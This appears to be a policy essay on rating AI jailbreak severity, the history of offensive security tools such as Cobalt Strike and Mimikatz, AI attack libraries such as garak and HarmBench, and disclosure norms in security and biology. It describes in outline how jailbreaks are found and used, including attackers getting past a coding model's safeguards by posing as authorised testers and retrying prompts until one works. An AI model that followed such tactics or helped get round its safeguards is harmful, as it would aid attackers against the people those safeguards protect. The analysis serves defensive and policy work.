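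Measuring severity against existing tools also lets one company's weak safeguards lower the rating of another company's jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, searched four leading models for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses may therefore get similar help from Grok, which would be a reason to score a Fable 5 jailbreak lower.

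Treating a jailbreak as less serious because its output is available elsewhere is a version of the argument that "someone else will publish it." That reasoning is sound for a developer deciding which of ten jailbreaks to fix first, since blocking freely available material protects few people. But a body that sets rules for the whole industry should ask what would happen if all the models blocked the request.

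### Who does the scoring?

Resilient Cyber objects that the scale would be owned by the companies whose models are being evaluated, which raises the same doubts as a software vendor grading its own bugs. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint, although it agrees that Amazon's jailbreak was minor.

The rule against lowering a score limits how far a developer can favour itself, but it applies only after somebody has scored capability gain. A developer has the most room for judgement in that scoring, because it chooses which other models and tools to compare. Capability gain was also Anthropic's main defence in June. Going by the company's own test results, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have rated CJS-0. Capability gain is still the right thing to ask about, but someone other than the developer should run the comparison.

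The scale also covers only cyberattacks. A jailbreak that makes a model help with a biological weapon gets no rating, though FAR.AI's tests included biological, chemical and nuclear requests. The scale doesn't account for where the model is running, either. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live systems, where the same jailbreak could do far more damage.

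The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, has since published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components much like Anthropic's, each scored from zero to three. Capability gain limits how high or low the overall rating can go. The Forum stresses that ordinary security practices should deal with a jailbreak scored zero, but that it isn't necessarily harmless. This version still concerns cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. A shared scale makes ratings easier to compare across companies, but developers still control it.

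Other scales measure different things. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, gives jailbreaks a score from 0 to 10, using a formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

Score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*D*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works, and *D* how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak with *S* and *D* both at 0.5 scores 7.0 if it works on every vendor and model tested, but about 3.7 if it works on one vendor in five and one model in ten. On Anthropic's scale, working everywhere doesn't raise the score, and might even reduce the capability gain because attackers could get the same help from any model. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many developers to warn, and Anthropic's is more useful to a developer deciding how much one model adds to the danger.

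OWASP, a non-profit that sets security guidance for software, is developing a broader system called AIVSS, which also covers problems such as tampering with training data. Resilient Cyber, whose author acknowledges being a founding member of the project, considers AIVSS the natural place for a jailbreak standard. Other members include staff from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also from NIST, CISA and the NSA, so developers would not be the only ones deciding how to rate flaws in their own models.

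### What the government lacked

CNAS concludes that the government had no established way to find out how serious the jailbreak was before choosing a response. It wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. They would then share the results within government and decide what the public could safely learn. If this process had existed in June, officials could have checked Anthropic's central claim by giving other models the same task.

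Three of the four criteria CNAS proposes resemble parts of Anthropic's scale: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and the number of people who can obtain the jailbreak. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out on its own. Anthropic does not score depth separately, although a jailbreak that works throughout a long task is much more useful for breaking into a network than one that produces a single paragraph.

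The response would depend on the assessment. A developer might patch the jailbreak, strengthen its general safeguards, restrict the model to people who have proved their identity or, in the worst cases, withdraw it. The government could also help likely targets improve their defences. An export control was badly suited to these choices because it sorted users by nationality, while the worry was what any user could make the model do. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the control was also on "very shaky legal ground".

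CNAS does not say which assessment should lead to which response. Anthropic has promised to begin emergency measures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. Intermediate cases are harder because two officials could agree that a jailbreak rates CJS-3 and still disagree about whether to switch off a model that hundreds of millions of people can use.

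## What does the record of public hacking tools say about releasing AI attack libraries?

On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak gets a higher severity score if it is easy to find and takes little skill to use. Publishing ready-made attack code makes both more likely. Companies and universities still publish AI attack libraries, which are collections of code for testing AI models against known attacks, because developers need to know which attacks their models can withstand.

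Ordinary software has had a counterpart to AI attack libraries for over twenty years in offensive security tools, which carry out attacks and are written for testing defences. Testers use them to break into their clients' networks with permission, but criminals and spies use them too. The history of three of these tools shows what can happen when people give attack code away, publish it to prove a point or sell it only to approved buyers.

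### Metasploit, Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike

HD Moore, a security researcher, released Metasploit in 2003. It collects exploits in one program, so a tester can choose one and try it on a computer instead of tracking down each exploit and adapting it by hand. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), the basic version is still free and open-source, and Rapid7 also sells a version with more automation and better reports.

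Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, noticed that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form that other software could recover. Microsoft did not consider this a serious problem, since an attacker would already need control of the computer. In 2011 Delpy published Mimikatz, a program that recovers the passwords, to show that an intruder who controls one office computer can use the passwords on it to log in to others. Attackers adopted the program for that purpose, and in 2017 the destructive malware NotPetya used code derived from it to spread through company networks. Microsoft made the passwords harder to recover in later versions of Windows.

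Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that imitates an intruder who is already inside a network and wants to stay there unnoticed. It dates from 2012, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Its makers checked who was buying it, but criminals pirated it. Britain's National Crime Agency says that illegal copies have been known since the mid-2010s as the "go-to" tool for breaking into networks. The legal version came with free training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use it. In 2021, attackers used an illegal copy against Ireland's health service. Microsoft reports that they had taken over more than 80% of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom.

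The sales restrictions also seem to have kept out some defenders. A statement in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) welcomes the police action against illegal copies but criticises the tool's previous owner for restrictions on selling it to cybersecurity vendors. Those vendors can use a copy to study how the tool behaves and make their products detect it.

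### The argument over publishing

Security specialists have argued about these tools for more than a decade. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes the critics as mostly people who work in defence. They say free tools arm attackers and spare them the expense of developing their own. An attacker who has to write and test a remote-control program spends money and time on it, and may make mistakes that give him away. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) reports another complaint, that attackers can hide among legitimate testers by using the same tools.

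Supporters reply that defenders learn from the tools how attacks work, that testers need up-to-date ones to give their clients a realistic test, and that the tools attract new people to an industry short of staff. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) mentions that a published tool also helps defenders prepare for a newly discovered technique. Delpy's case supports both sides. Without a working demonstration, Microsoft might have gone on treating the stored passwords as a minor issue, but the same demonstration saved NotPetya's developers some work.

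Neither side had much evidence. Most studies count how often attackers use public information or tools, and few measure what defenders gain.

### Does disclosure cause more attacks?

The best evidence on timing comes from a 2015 paper by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure, when the finder publishes a vulnerability at once, than when the finder tells the vendor first. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks for signs of attack, at 960 firms, as they explain in LSE Business Review. According to a summary of the paper, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers matched them with the US database's descriptions of each vulnerability.

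The total number of attacks was about the same in both groups. Attacks began sooner after full disclosure, but they also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that publication led defenders to act faster too, and that attackers moved on once their attacks stopped working. They say the result doesn't settle which kind of disclosure is better. An earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found slightly fewer attacks overall after immediate disclosure.

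Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many vulnerabilities, according to *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. The researchers suggest that attackers may choose busy periods because defenders are stretched then. If that is right, publishing attack details is riskier in 2026 than in 2006, because AI tools are producing more bug reports than maintainers can handle.

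The study can't fully show that disclosure caused the difference, because vulnerabilities weren't assigned to the two groups at random. Finders may have been quicker to publish bugs that were also easy to exploit, and adjusting for each bug's known characteristics only partly corrects for this. Alerts also record attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed. A detection system may miss attacks it isn't yet set up to recognise, so some attacks on privately reported bugs may have started earlier than the data show.

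Mitra and Ransbotham studied information about vulnerabilities, but a working exploit saves an attacker more effort than a description does. Recorded Future (2025) counted 161 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of 2025, and 42% of them had public exploit code. Public code is therefore often available for the bugs attackers use, but they exploited more than half of these bugs without it. These figures don't show how many attacks the code caused. Estimating that would require knowing how often attackers exploit similar vulnerabilities that have no public code. It would also require knowing whether the code came out before or after the attacks, because some researchers write exploits in response to attacks already under way.

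### Public code inside malware

In 2020 Paul Litvak of the Israeli security company Intezer tried to find out which groups were using public tools. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) says he compared the code of 80 open-source projects with thousands of malware samples that security companies had already attributed to particular groups, and relied on published reports for another 29 tools written in scripting languages. This makes 109 tools, though ZDNet gives the total as 129.

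Litvak wrote software that compiled each project in many different ways and searched for the resulting patterns, so that he could catch code that attackers had built into larger programs. He found public code in malware from attackers at every skill level, from criminals who pasted it in without understanding it to government hackers. Intezer's *Turning open source against malware* (2020) reports, for example, that one library for hiding code in a computer's memory turned up in the malware of five groups or families, including Lazarus, which researchers link to North Korea, and the criminal operation Trickbot.

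However, attackers were selective. Mimikatz dominated the tools for moving from one computer to another, but few groups used public tools for stealing saved passwords and similar data. According to Litvak, as reported by ZDNet, criminals could already get better ones on underground forums. Attackers also rarely used public tools that took real understanding to operate, even powerful ones.

Litvak's map shows that attackers use public tools, but not what they would have done without them. The exceptions offer some evidence on that question. Where the underground market already offered something better, withholding a public tool would have made little difference. Where attackers avoided a tool because it was hard to use, they were presumably unwilling or unable to do the extra work themselves, so an easier version might have let them do something new. This supports the critics' claim that free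 tools save work for attackers, at least the less skilled ones.

A public tool can also help skilled attackers hide their identity. Turla, a hacking group that researchers associate with the Russian state, could certainly have written its own tool, but it used Metasploit to get into networks. The Daily Swig quotes Litvak as saying that if an attempt failed, investigators found only the traces of a program that anyone could have used.

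Attackers' reliance on public code also helps defenders find malware. In June 2020, Intezer searched for programs that used one memory library and found many Lazarus tools that antivirus software had almost entirely missed. Litvak advises people who publish tools to make them complicated, or at least to include unusual values that defenders can search for. For example, the passes that Mimikatz forges for Windows networks are valid for ten years by default, which no normal pass would be.

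Litvak doubted the value of complete remote-control tools in particular, because they give an attacker everything needed for the next break-in. That seems reasonable, but he did not measure the benefits of public hacking tools, and he told The Daily Swig that hard data on those benefits was missing.

### Taking a tool back

The campaign against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike tested whether a tool's owner can limit its misuse after losing control of it. Fortra, which bought the product in 2020, began working with Microsoft and an association of health organisations in 2023 to disrupt servers that ran pirated copies, using court orders and technical measures. In one week of June 2024, police forces and companies targeted 690 of these installations in 27 countries, and the National Crime Agency says that 593 were offline by the end of that week.

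In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* claimed that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Two security companies that track attack servers, Recorded Future and one whose figures appear in Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), found smaller changes.

| Who counted | What they counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
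| Fortra | Unauthorised copies in use | Down 80% between 2023 and early 2025 |
| Bridewell | Cobalt Strike servers | Down at least 34% between 2024 and 2025 |
| Recorded Future | Cobalt Strike servers | A "slight decline" between 2024 and 2025 |

These figures may not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and the two security companies can't always tell a licensed copy from a pirated one. Fortra has an interest in reporting a large number and didn't explain how it counted. Bridewell's figure is unreliable too, because another passage of the same report lists Cobalt Strike at more than 6,000 internet addresses in 2025, which would mean hardly any fall. Illegal use has probably declined, but by an unknown amount.

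Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the attack-tool servers that Recorded Future found in 2025, and Metasploit came second with over 10%. They were also the two most popular in 2020, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Cobalt Strike may have persisted partly because of where its servers are. Bridewell found 42% of them in China, and none of the police forces named in the 2024 operation was Chinese. Another reason, according to Recorded Future, is that criminals have long had the program's leaked source code.

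If attackers simply switch to another tool, the campaign has achieved less than the counts suggest. Bridewell tracked roughly 2,250 servers running Sliver, a free alternative, in 2024 and 2,381 in 2025. Sliver's share of the attack tools Bridewell tracked rose from about 15% to 23%, mainly because the total fell from over 15,000 addresses to 10,272. This is weak evidence against a large switch to Sliver, although some attackers may have moved to tools that Bridewell can't see.

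Selling selectively has also failed to keep other tools from criminals. Recorded Future lists three fully closed, commercial tools among the twenty most common, and says two of them, Brute Ratel and Venom, have leaked to criminal forums. Still, Fortra could go to court over illegal copies of its product. Sliver's developers have no such claim because they have given everyone permission to copy it.

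### Five AI attack libraries

The best-known AI attack libraries do rather different jobs.

| Library | Who published it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | IBM, in 2018 | Whether altered inputs fool a model, or tampered training data corrupts it, and whether outsiders can copy the model or learn what data trained it |
| TextAttack | University of Virginia researchers, in 2020 | Whether rewording a text changes a language model's judgement of it |
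| garak | Leon Derczynski, in 2023; NVIDIA now maintains it | Whether a chatbot fails any of a large set of known attacks |
| PyRIT | Microsoft, in 2024 | Whether a generative AI product resists many prompts, including ones that adapt to its replies |
| HarmBench | The Center for AI Safety and university researchers, in 2024 | How well different attacks and defences compare on the same 510 harmful requests |

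ART and TextAttack come from research on adversarial examples. A bank could use ART to check whether small changes to a transaction make the bank's fraud detector miss it. Developers can also use both libraries for defence by adding the altered examples to a model's training data.

The other three concern models that generate text. garak works like a vulnerability scanner, sending a model a long series of prompts and reporting how often each kind succeeds. PyRIT is more of a toolkit for specialists, who decide what to look for and let the program handle the repetitive work. HarmBench makes results from different research groups comparable. If one group tests its jailbreak on easy requests and another on hard ones, nobody can tell which jailbreak is stronger, so HarmBench gives both groups the same requests and the same way of judging the answers. The HarmBench paper compares 18 attack methods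 on 33 models and defences.

Researchers can't easily tell how often attackers use these libraries. Litvak could search for public code in malware because attackers leave their malware on victims' computers. Someone who uses a library to find a working jailbreak leaves only a prompt in the records of the company that runs the model, and the prompt may not show which program produced it. An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no outside record. A lack of reported misuse would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety for an AI library than for Metasploit.

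### Who gains from an AI attack library?

A network administrator who breaks into her own server with Metasploit can usually install a patch and rerun the test, because most Metasploit exploits target vulnerabilities that have already been patched. Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz test for less specific problems, such as intruders going unnoticed, but she can still respond to a failure by changing a setting or adding a detection rule.

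A company that runs the vulnerability scanner garak on a chatbot built on somebody else's model can't retrain the model, but it can add a filter, restrict what the chatbot can do or switch suppliers. The model's developer can do more, but its fixes are often partial. A failed test can still help the company decide what the chatbot should have access to.

Attackers probably save less work with an AI library than with Cobalt Strike. Skilled programmers need a long time to write a program that controls hundreds of computers without being noticed, and Cobalt Strike provides one ready-made. Many jailbreaks are text that an attacker can copy from a forum. Some of the automated attacks in HarmBench are an exception, because they need knowledge of machine learning, substantial computing and access to a model's parameters. A library makes those attacks available to people who could not have built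 them, much as Metasploit did for exploits.

Litvak's advice about unusual values only partly applies to AI attack libraries. A developer can easily block the exact prompts in a public library, and should, but an attacker can ask any language model to reword them. Computer code is harder to disguise, which is why Litvak recommended searching for code patterns instead of text. Blocking the exact prompts can also mislead people who use the library to test a model, because a model that blocks every prompt in garak will pass even if it fails on a slightly different wording.

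Limiting who gets an AI attack library would probably work worse than it did for Cobalt Strike. Most of the attacks are already described in research papers, and a set of prompts is small enough to post anywhere. Using a prompt also doesn't require a server that investigators can find and take offline, as using a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike does. Restrictions would mainly affect students, small companies and the independent researchers who test models without the developers' help. For hosted models, it is better to intervene through the company that runs the model, which sees every request and can suspend an account that sends thousands of attacks without permission.

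A publisher can also limit what goes into a library without limiting who can get it. The software that sends prompts and counts failures is useful to every tester and gives an attacker very little. A new universal jailbreak that still works on current models would help attackers much more, and fewer testers need it. The maintainers of PyRIT or garak could leave such a jailbreak out until the affected developers have had time to respond, just as exploit writers can wait for a patch before publishing.

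### Are AI attacks too unreliable to be dangerous?

The last of the four differences that Lohn and Hoffman described in 2022 was that published attacks on machine learning are less useful in practice than ordinary exploits, and so less risky to publish. If they were right, most of the caution above would be unnecessary. Researchers often assumed that an attacker had the necessary access without showing how he would get it. The attacks also tended to fail outside the laboratory, where lighting changes, sensors pick up noise and a system may have a second sensor to check the first. Lohn and Hoffman thought such attacks were more useful as warnings than for attacking real systems.

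Their example was a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from an image-recognition system. The pattern has to work from every angle, because the system needs to recognise the launcher only once. If the pattern works on 99% of video frames and each frame is independent, the chance that it works on every frame for ten seconds at 30 frames a second is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The real chance would be higher, because neighbouring frames look alike.

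With a jailbreak, the odds favor the attacker instead, because the attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. A prompt that works 5% of the time looks unreliable in a research paper but has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 60 attempts. Access is also rarely an obstacle, since anyone can type into a public chatbot, and Aim needed only an employee's email address to reach Copilot.

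Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 goes against the fourth difference for language models. EchoLeak got past the filter on a commercial product, and the first jailbreak in CERT/CC's note worked on eight services. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. They had got past the model's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security company doing authorised tests. They would not have needed an attack library for such a simple deception.

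Other results show that AI attacks can still be unreliable. Jailbreaks developed on an open-weight model rarely worked unchanged on customised versions of it. FAR.AI cheaply found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Criminals also don't always use attacks that work, especially when an ordinary fraudulent email will do. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer.

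The fourth difference is therefore still a reasonable assumption for attacks on cameras and other physical sensors, but no longer a safe one for language models. A published prompt may work on one company's model and not on another's. The harm also depends on what the product can do, since a prompt that only gets an offensive poem out of a simple chatbot may get an assistant with access to a company's files to leak them. Before publishing an attack, a researcher can try it on the main current models and consider what products built on them can do.

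Lohn and Hoffman's second reason for publishing working attacks has held up better. A company with a customised model can't tell from a version number whether it is vulnerable, so it often has to try the attack. If researchers publish only a description, defenders may be unable to test their models, while a capable attacker can work out the missing details.

### AI that attacks ordinary software

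ART and garak attack AI models. Some newer tools use an AI model to attack ordinary networks and programs, doing the job of a human tester who chooses and runs tools such as Metasploit. Releasing these newer tools is a different question, because they find vulnerabilities like PaperView's, which a vendor can patch completely. Defenders can therefore act on almost everything these tools find.

But these tools also require less skill from attackers than Metasploit does. Metasploit provides the exploit, but its user must decide which systems to attack and what to do after breaking in. An AI model can make those decisions too, as Mythos Preview did when it took over AISI's undefended test network.

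Language models weaken Litvak's advice to make tools complicated. The advice relied on attackers being unwilling to learn difficult tools, and a language model can read the manual for them. The tools on Litvak's map that attackers ignored in 2020 may become more popular for the same reason. According to Anthropic, the hackers who misused Claude Code relied mainly on publicly available security tools.

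It is not yet clear how much this has changed ordinary crime. Bridewell says AI sped up attackers' research, exploit writing and deception in 2025 but did not replace their existing methods. Recorded Future had not yet seen attackers widely use AI to run their servers, though it expected this use to grow. Both published their assessments in early 2026, before the jump in cyber abilities that AISI recorded that April.

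A publisher's control over an AI attack tool depends on where the model runs. Customers of a hosted model receive answers instead of a copy of the program, so they can't pirate it as criminals pirated Cobalt Strike. The provider can check customers' identities and close their accounts, although some may give false names or steal other people's logins. If the tool works equally well with an open-weight model, its publisher has no more control than the publisher of Metasploit.

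Publishers of these tools can still give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Vendors would probably not finish patching in time, but every bug they fixed would stay fixed, no matter how good the next tool is.

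## Should AI research keep security's openness or adopt biology's caution?

Metasploit and garak come from computer security, where researchers distrust secrecy. Specialists in preventing biological attacks are wary of publishing, at least when a result would help someone make a dangerous virus. AI researchers have borrowed arguments from both fields, and these conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different kinds of secret.

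### A cipher the enemy can steal

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a good military cipher. The most famous is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. An army that follows this rule keeps secret only the key, the setting that determines how each message is scrambled. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, the army changes the key and keeps using the same machines. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used".

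*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), which asks what AI researchers can learn from this tradition, concedes that hiding a design gives some protection, because an attacker first has to work out how it functions. Relying on that protection is a mistake, because the designer may have no other defence when the secret gets out. Hidden designs also tend to be weaker because fewer people have checked them. The American standards agency NIST therefore chooses new encryption methods through public contests, in which outsiders try to break the candidates before anyone depends on them.

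Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish every detail of a system, and openness doesn't guarantee security. Schneier warned in 1999 that open-source code is more secure only when people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

### Why publish an attack?

The argument for publishing attacks dates back at least to Kerckhoffs. *Thoughts on Offensive Security Research* (2017) quotes a nineteenth-century writer on locks who wanted honest people to know about weaknesses because "the dishonest are tolerably certain to be the first to apply this knowledge practically".

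Software later provided better evidence for openness, when vendors ignored private reports of vulnerabilities until researchers began publishing them. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* finds similar obstacles in AI, where some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings.

People who have nothing to do with the product can also learn from attacks. Basin and Capkun (2012) argue in *The Research Value of Publishing Attacks* that security research improves when people share what they learn from attacks. An attack paper can show which kinds of flaw deserve more study and exactly what a system guarantees. In their view, a good attack paper offers insight beyond the attack itself, such as a way to prevent it.

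Research on anonymous data shows that publishing an attack can help even when there is no patch. Companies and public bodies used to remove the names from personal data and put the rest online. Some computer scientists had doubts, but organisations largely ignored them until researchers identified people in supposedly anonymous data from Netflix, AOL and population registers. Latanya Sweeney, for example, identified people in American medical data from their date of birth, gender and postal code.

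Publishing these attacks did little for the people whose data was already online, and may have left them worse off, because nobody could withdraw the data. But organisations now seem less willing to publish such data. Computer scientists also developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much anyone can learn about one person from a set of statistics.

This is a better precedent for capability findings than a patched bug, because nobody can withdraw a published capability either. However, organisations could protect people from then on by no longer publishing their data. Protecting people from voice fraud takes much more work, since they can't stop using the telephone.

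### Two text generators

Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington applied the case for openness to fake news in June 2019, when they released Grover. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers gave three reasons:

- The danger was limited. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with at least 92% accuracy, and propagandists would need a lot of human labour to keep its text on message.
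- Copying it was easy. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, and a serious propagandist could afford a bigger one.
- Defenders needed it. A detector has to cope with the strongest available generator, and Grover flagged 96% of GPT-2's articles as fake without having trained on any of them.

The third reason has the most evidence, because the detector worked on a model built by someone else. The second reason applies to defenders as well as attackers, since a large platform could also have spent $35,000 on a generator.

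The first reason could only hold temporarily. In September 2019 Salesforce released CTRL and, in *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, called it the largest language model anyone had publicly released. It had 1.63 billion parameters and came with codes that let users choose the style, content and task (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, *CTRL*, 2019). This doesn't show that CTRL could write effective propaganda, but it was designed to reduce the limitation that Zellers had found reassuring.

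Richard Socher defended CTRL's full release by comparing it to security research. The CTRL paper gives an email address with "monitoring" in its name, presumably for reports of misuse, but Salesforce could not have recalled the model after releasing it.

Zellers was more cautious than Socher. His team gave everyone the code and the smaller versions of Grover, but at first only research teams that applied could get the largest, and it was shared with more than 30 of them. He wanted the field to agree on norms that would encourage reproducible research but discourage the release of attacks before defences existed. Among other things, he suggested letting peer reviewers vote on whether to release a full model. This approach is closer to CVD than to full disclosure.

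### More dangerous than what?

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave a more careful version of the argument that attackers gain little from a release. They asked critics of open-weight models to show marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines.

Many alarming demonstrations don't test how well people would do without the model. *Thoughts on open source AI* (Marks, 2023) mentions a hackathon in which a version of Llama 2, customised with virology data, gave participants useful instructions for obtaining and releasing the 1918 influenza virus. Marks points out that nobody knows how much worse they would have done with only the internet, which a second group without the model would have shown.

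The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes a related reply to fears about biological weapons, that knowing what's in a virology textbook isn't enough to make one. If so, a model adds little risk by repeating the textbook but might add a great deal if it could guide a beginner through the practical work. Marginal risk therefore has to be measured again for each new generation of models.

The result also depends on the starting point. Suppose that 1,000 people can commit a certain fraud, and that each of ten releases increases the number by 10%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what was available the day before, but after the tenth release about 2,600 people can commit the fraud. To show the total increase, developers should report how each release compares with the tools available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with those available today.

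### Keeping quiet about viruses

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. *When Biology Becomes Software* (2019), an essay on Schneier's website, gives the example of DNA sequences that could encode new pathogens that have no cure. Someone who has the sequence may not need a sample of the pathogen, so securing laboratory samples is no longer enough.

In 2018 Gregory Lewis and colleagues argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that biology's existing security rules were poorly suited to handling dangerous information. They wanted scientists to consider the danger before starting an experiment, when they can still choose a safer one. Scientists would also consider how much a result would help good and bad actors, then disclose it in the way that most favours the good ones. Under their proposal, scientists would still publish most biology research.

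Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, makes the case for caution from experience of both fields, although he had worked in biosecurity for only about a year. He admires three habits of security researchers that he thinks would be harmful in biosecurity:

- They publish detailed accounts of how they found a weakness, so that others can find similar ones.
- They try to break every new system, and release tools that automate the search.
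- They keep investigating when someone tells them they don't need to know.

He argues that these habits work because people can repair software fairly quickly and cheaply. In biology, a specific remedy can take years to develop, a general one may be impossible, and protecting people in the meantime could be enormously expensive.

Kaufman asks security researchers to imagine a world in which their field never developed. Cars drive themselves and robots perform surgery, but all the software is as insecure as it was in the early days of the internet, and the people who wrote it have moved on. The only reason nobody has caused a disaster is that the people who could are busy with other things. Suddenly adopting today's disclosure practices in that world would reveal thousands of vulnerabilities to attackers long before anyone could fix them.

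The thought experiment is a strong argument against sudden openness but a weaker one for permanent silence, because the insecure cars stay insecure until somebody repairs them, and someone with the necessary skill may eventually want to cause a disaster. Marks calls the build-up of undiscovered weaknesses a "security overhang". Silence is most useful in Kaufman's world if a few people use the time to fix the cars, just as delaying publication of a new fraud method helps most if banks use the delay to prepare.

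Not all biologists share this caution. Kaufman says that an older norm, from when natural disease was the main threat, is even more open than computer security's, since nature can't learn from published research. He considers that older norm a poor fit for a world in which people might start an epidemic deliberately. But he also regrets that caution slows progress by keeping people from openly discussing what worries them most.

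### Is AI closer to biology?

Marks tentatively suggests in a footnote that the dangers of open-weight AI may have more in common with biology than with software, though he says he endorses only about half of the post. According to *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, the comparison would make AI more of a government responsibility than people usually assume.

The main proposal in Marks's post comes from software. Before an open-weight model was released, someone would test what new kinds of harm it made possible and tell the people who could prepare. The developer could release the model once society could withstand the harm. If the model could write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, a good detector would have to be widely available first.

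Unlike CVD, the proposal has no deadline. If a defence took ten years, the developer would have to wait that long. Marks recognises that other companies could then delay their preparations forever, and suggests that governments fine those that do. One reader replied that nobody would have a reason to certify that a model was ready, so the rule would amount to a ban for all but the largest developers.

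A fixed waiting period would prevent endless delay, but it could also let the developer release the model before any defence existed. In software, publishing on the deadline gives users a decent chance of getting a patch soon afterwards. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, releasing it on schedule would not produce a vaccine any faster than a public warning would. It seems better to set a deadline for a public warning and decide separately about releasing the model.

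*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* objects that AI lacks much of what makes biology's rules work. Biologists have a personal reason to follow safety rules, because they may infect themselves if they are careless. AI developers face no immediate danger of that kind, and it is unclear what they should report. The essay also says that there is no body to report to, which is less true now that developers can take some findings to government testers or the Frontier Model Forum. But these channels are mostly voluntary, so copying biology's secrecy without its oversight would leave AI companies largely supervising themselves.

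### A design or a recipe

Kerckhoffs told people who build defences to assume that the enemy knows how the defence works. It doesn't follow that anyone should give the enemy a weapon he lacks. A company that screens DNA orders should use software that still works after a poisoner has read its code, but it has no reason to publish instructions for making the poison. Public scrutiny would also improve the instructions, which would help the poisoner.

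Security's habits and biology's also rest on different assumptions about what attackers already know and whether publication leads to a fix.

| What someone might keep secret | Defence or attack? | Would attackers learn it anyway? | Does publishing it lead to a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a cipher works | Defence | Its designer should assume so | Yes, because people can replace a weak cipher |
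| How a chatbot's filter works | Defence | Partly, by testing it | Often, though the fix may be partial |
| A working universal jailbreak | Attack | Often, because many people are looking | Partly, because a new wording may work |
| Instructions for making a dangerous virus | Attack | Few could work them out alone | Rarely, and perhaps only after years |

The case for openness is strongest for the cipher and weakest for the virus. AI research produces findings of all four kinds, so a single norm for the whole field would be too secretive for some and too open for others.

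Even Kerckhoffs's advice about defences needs changes for AI. He could separate a public design from a secret key, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may contain private information. Publishing the measure used to judge a system can also make the system less useful, because people learn to game the measure. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* reports no good parallel for this in security. If someone steals a model, its developer has no key to change, and the thief can keep the copy and train away its safeguards.

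A developer can still follow the spirit of the principle by publishing how its filter works, how it tested the filter and how often the filter failed, while keeping the test questions private. Outsiders could then judge the method but couldn't train a model on the answers.

### Privacy researchers don't follow the norm

CVD is not universal, even within computing. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, by Koch, Hartung and colleagues, compares papers that reported security vulnerabilities with papers that reported breaches of users' privacy. The papers appeared between 2018 and 2025 at ten leading conferences, most of which publish both kinds of research.

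| What the paper reported | Security (23 papers) | Privacy (19 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling everyone responsible | 16 | 4 |
| Telling only some of them | 1 | 3 |
| No disclosure | 6 | 12 |

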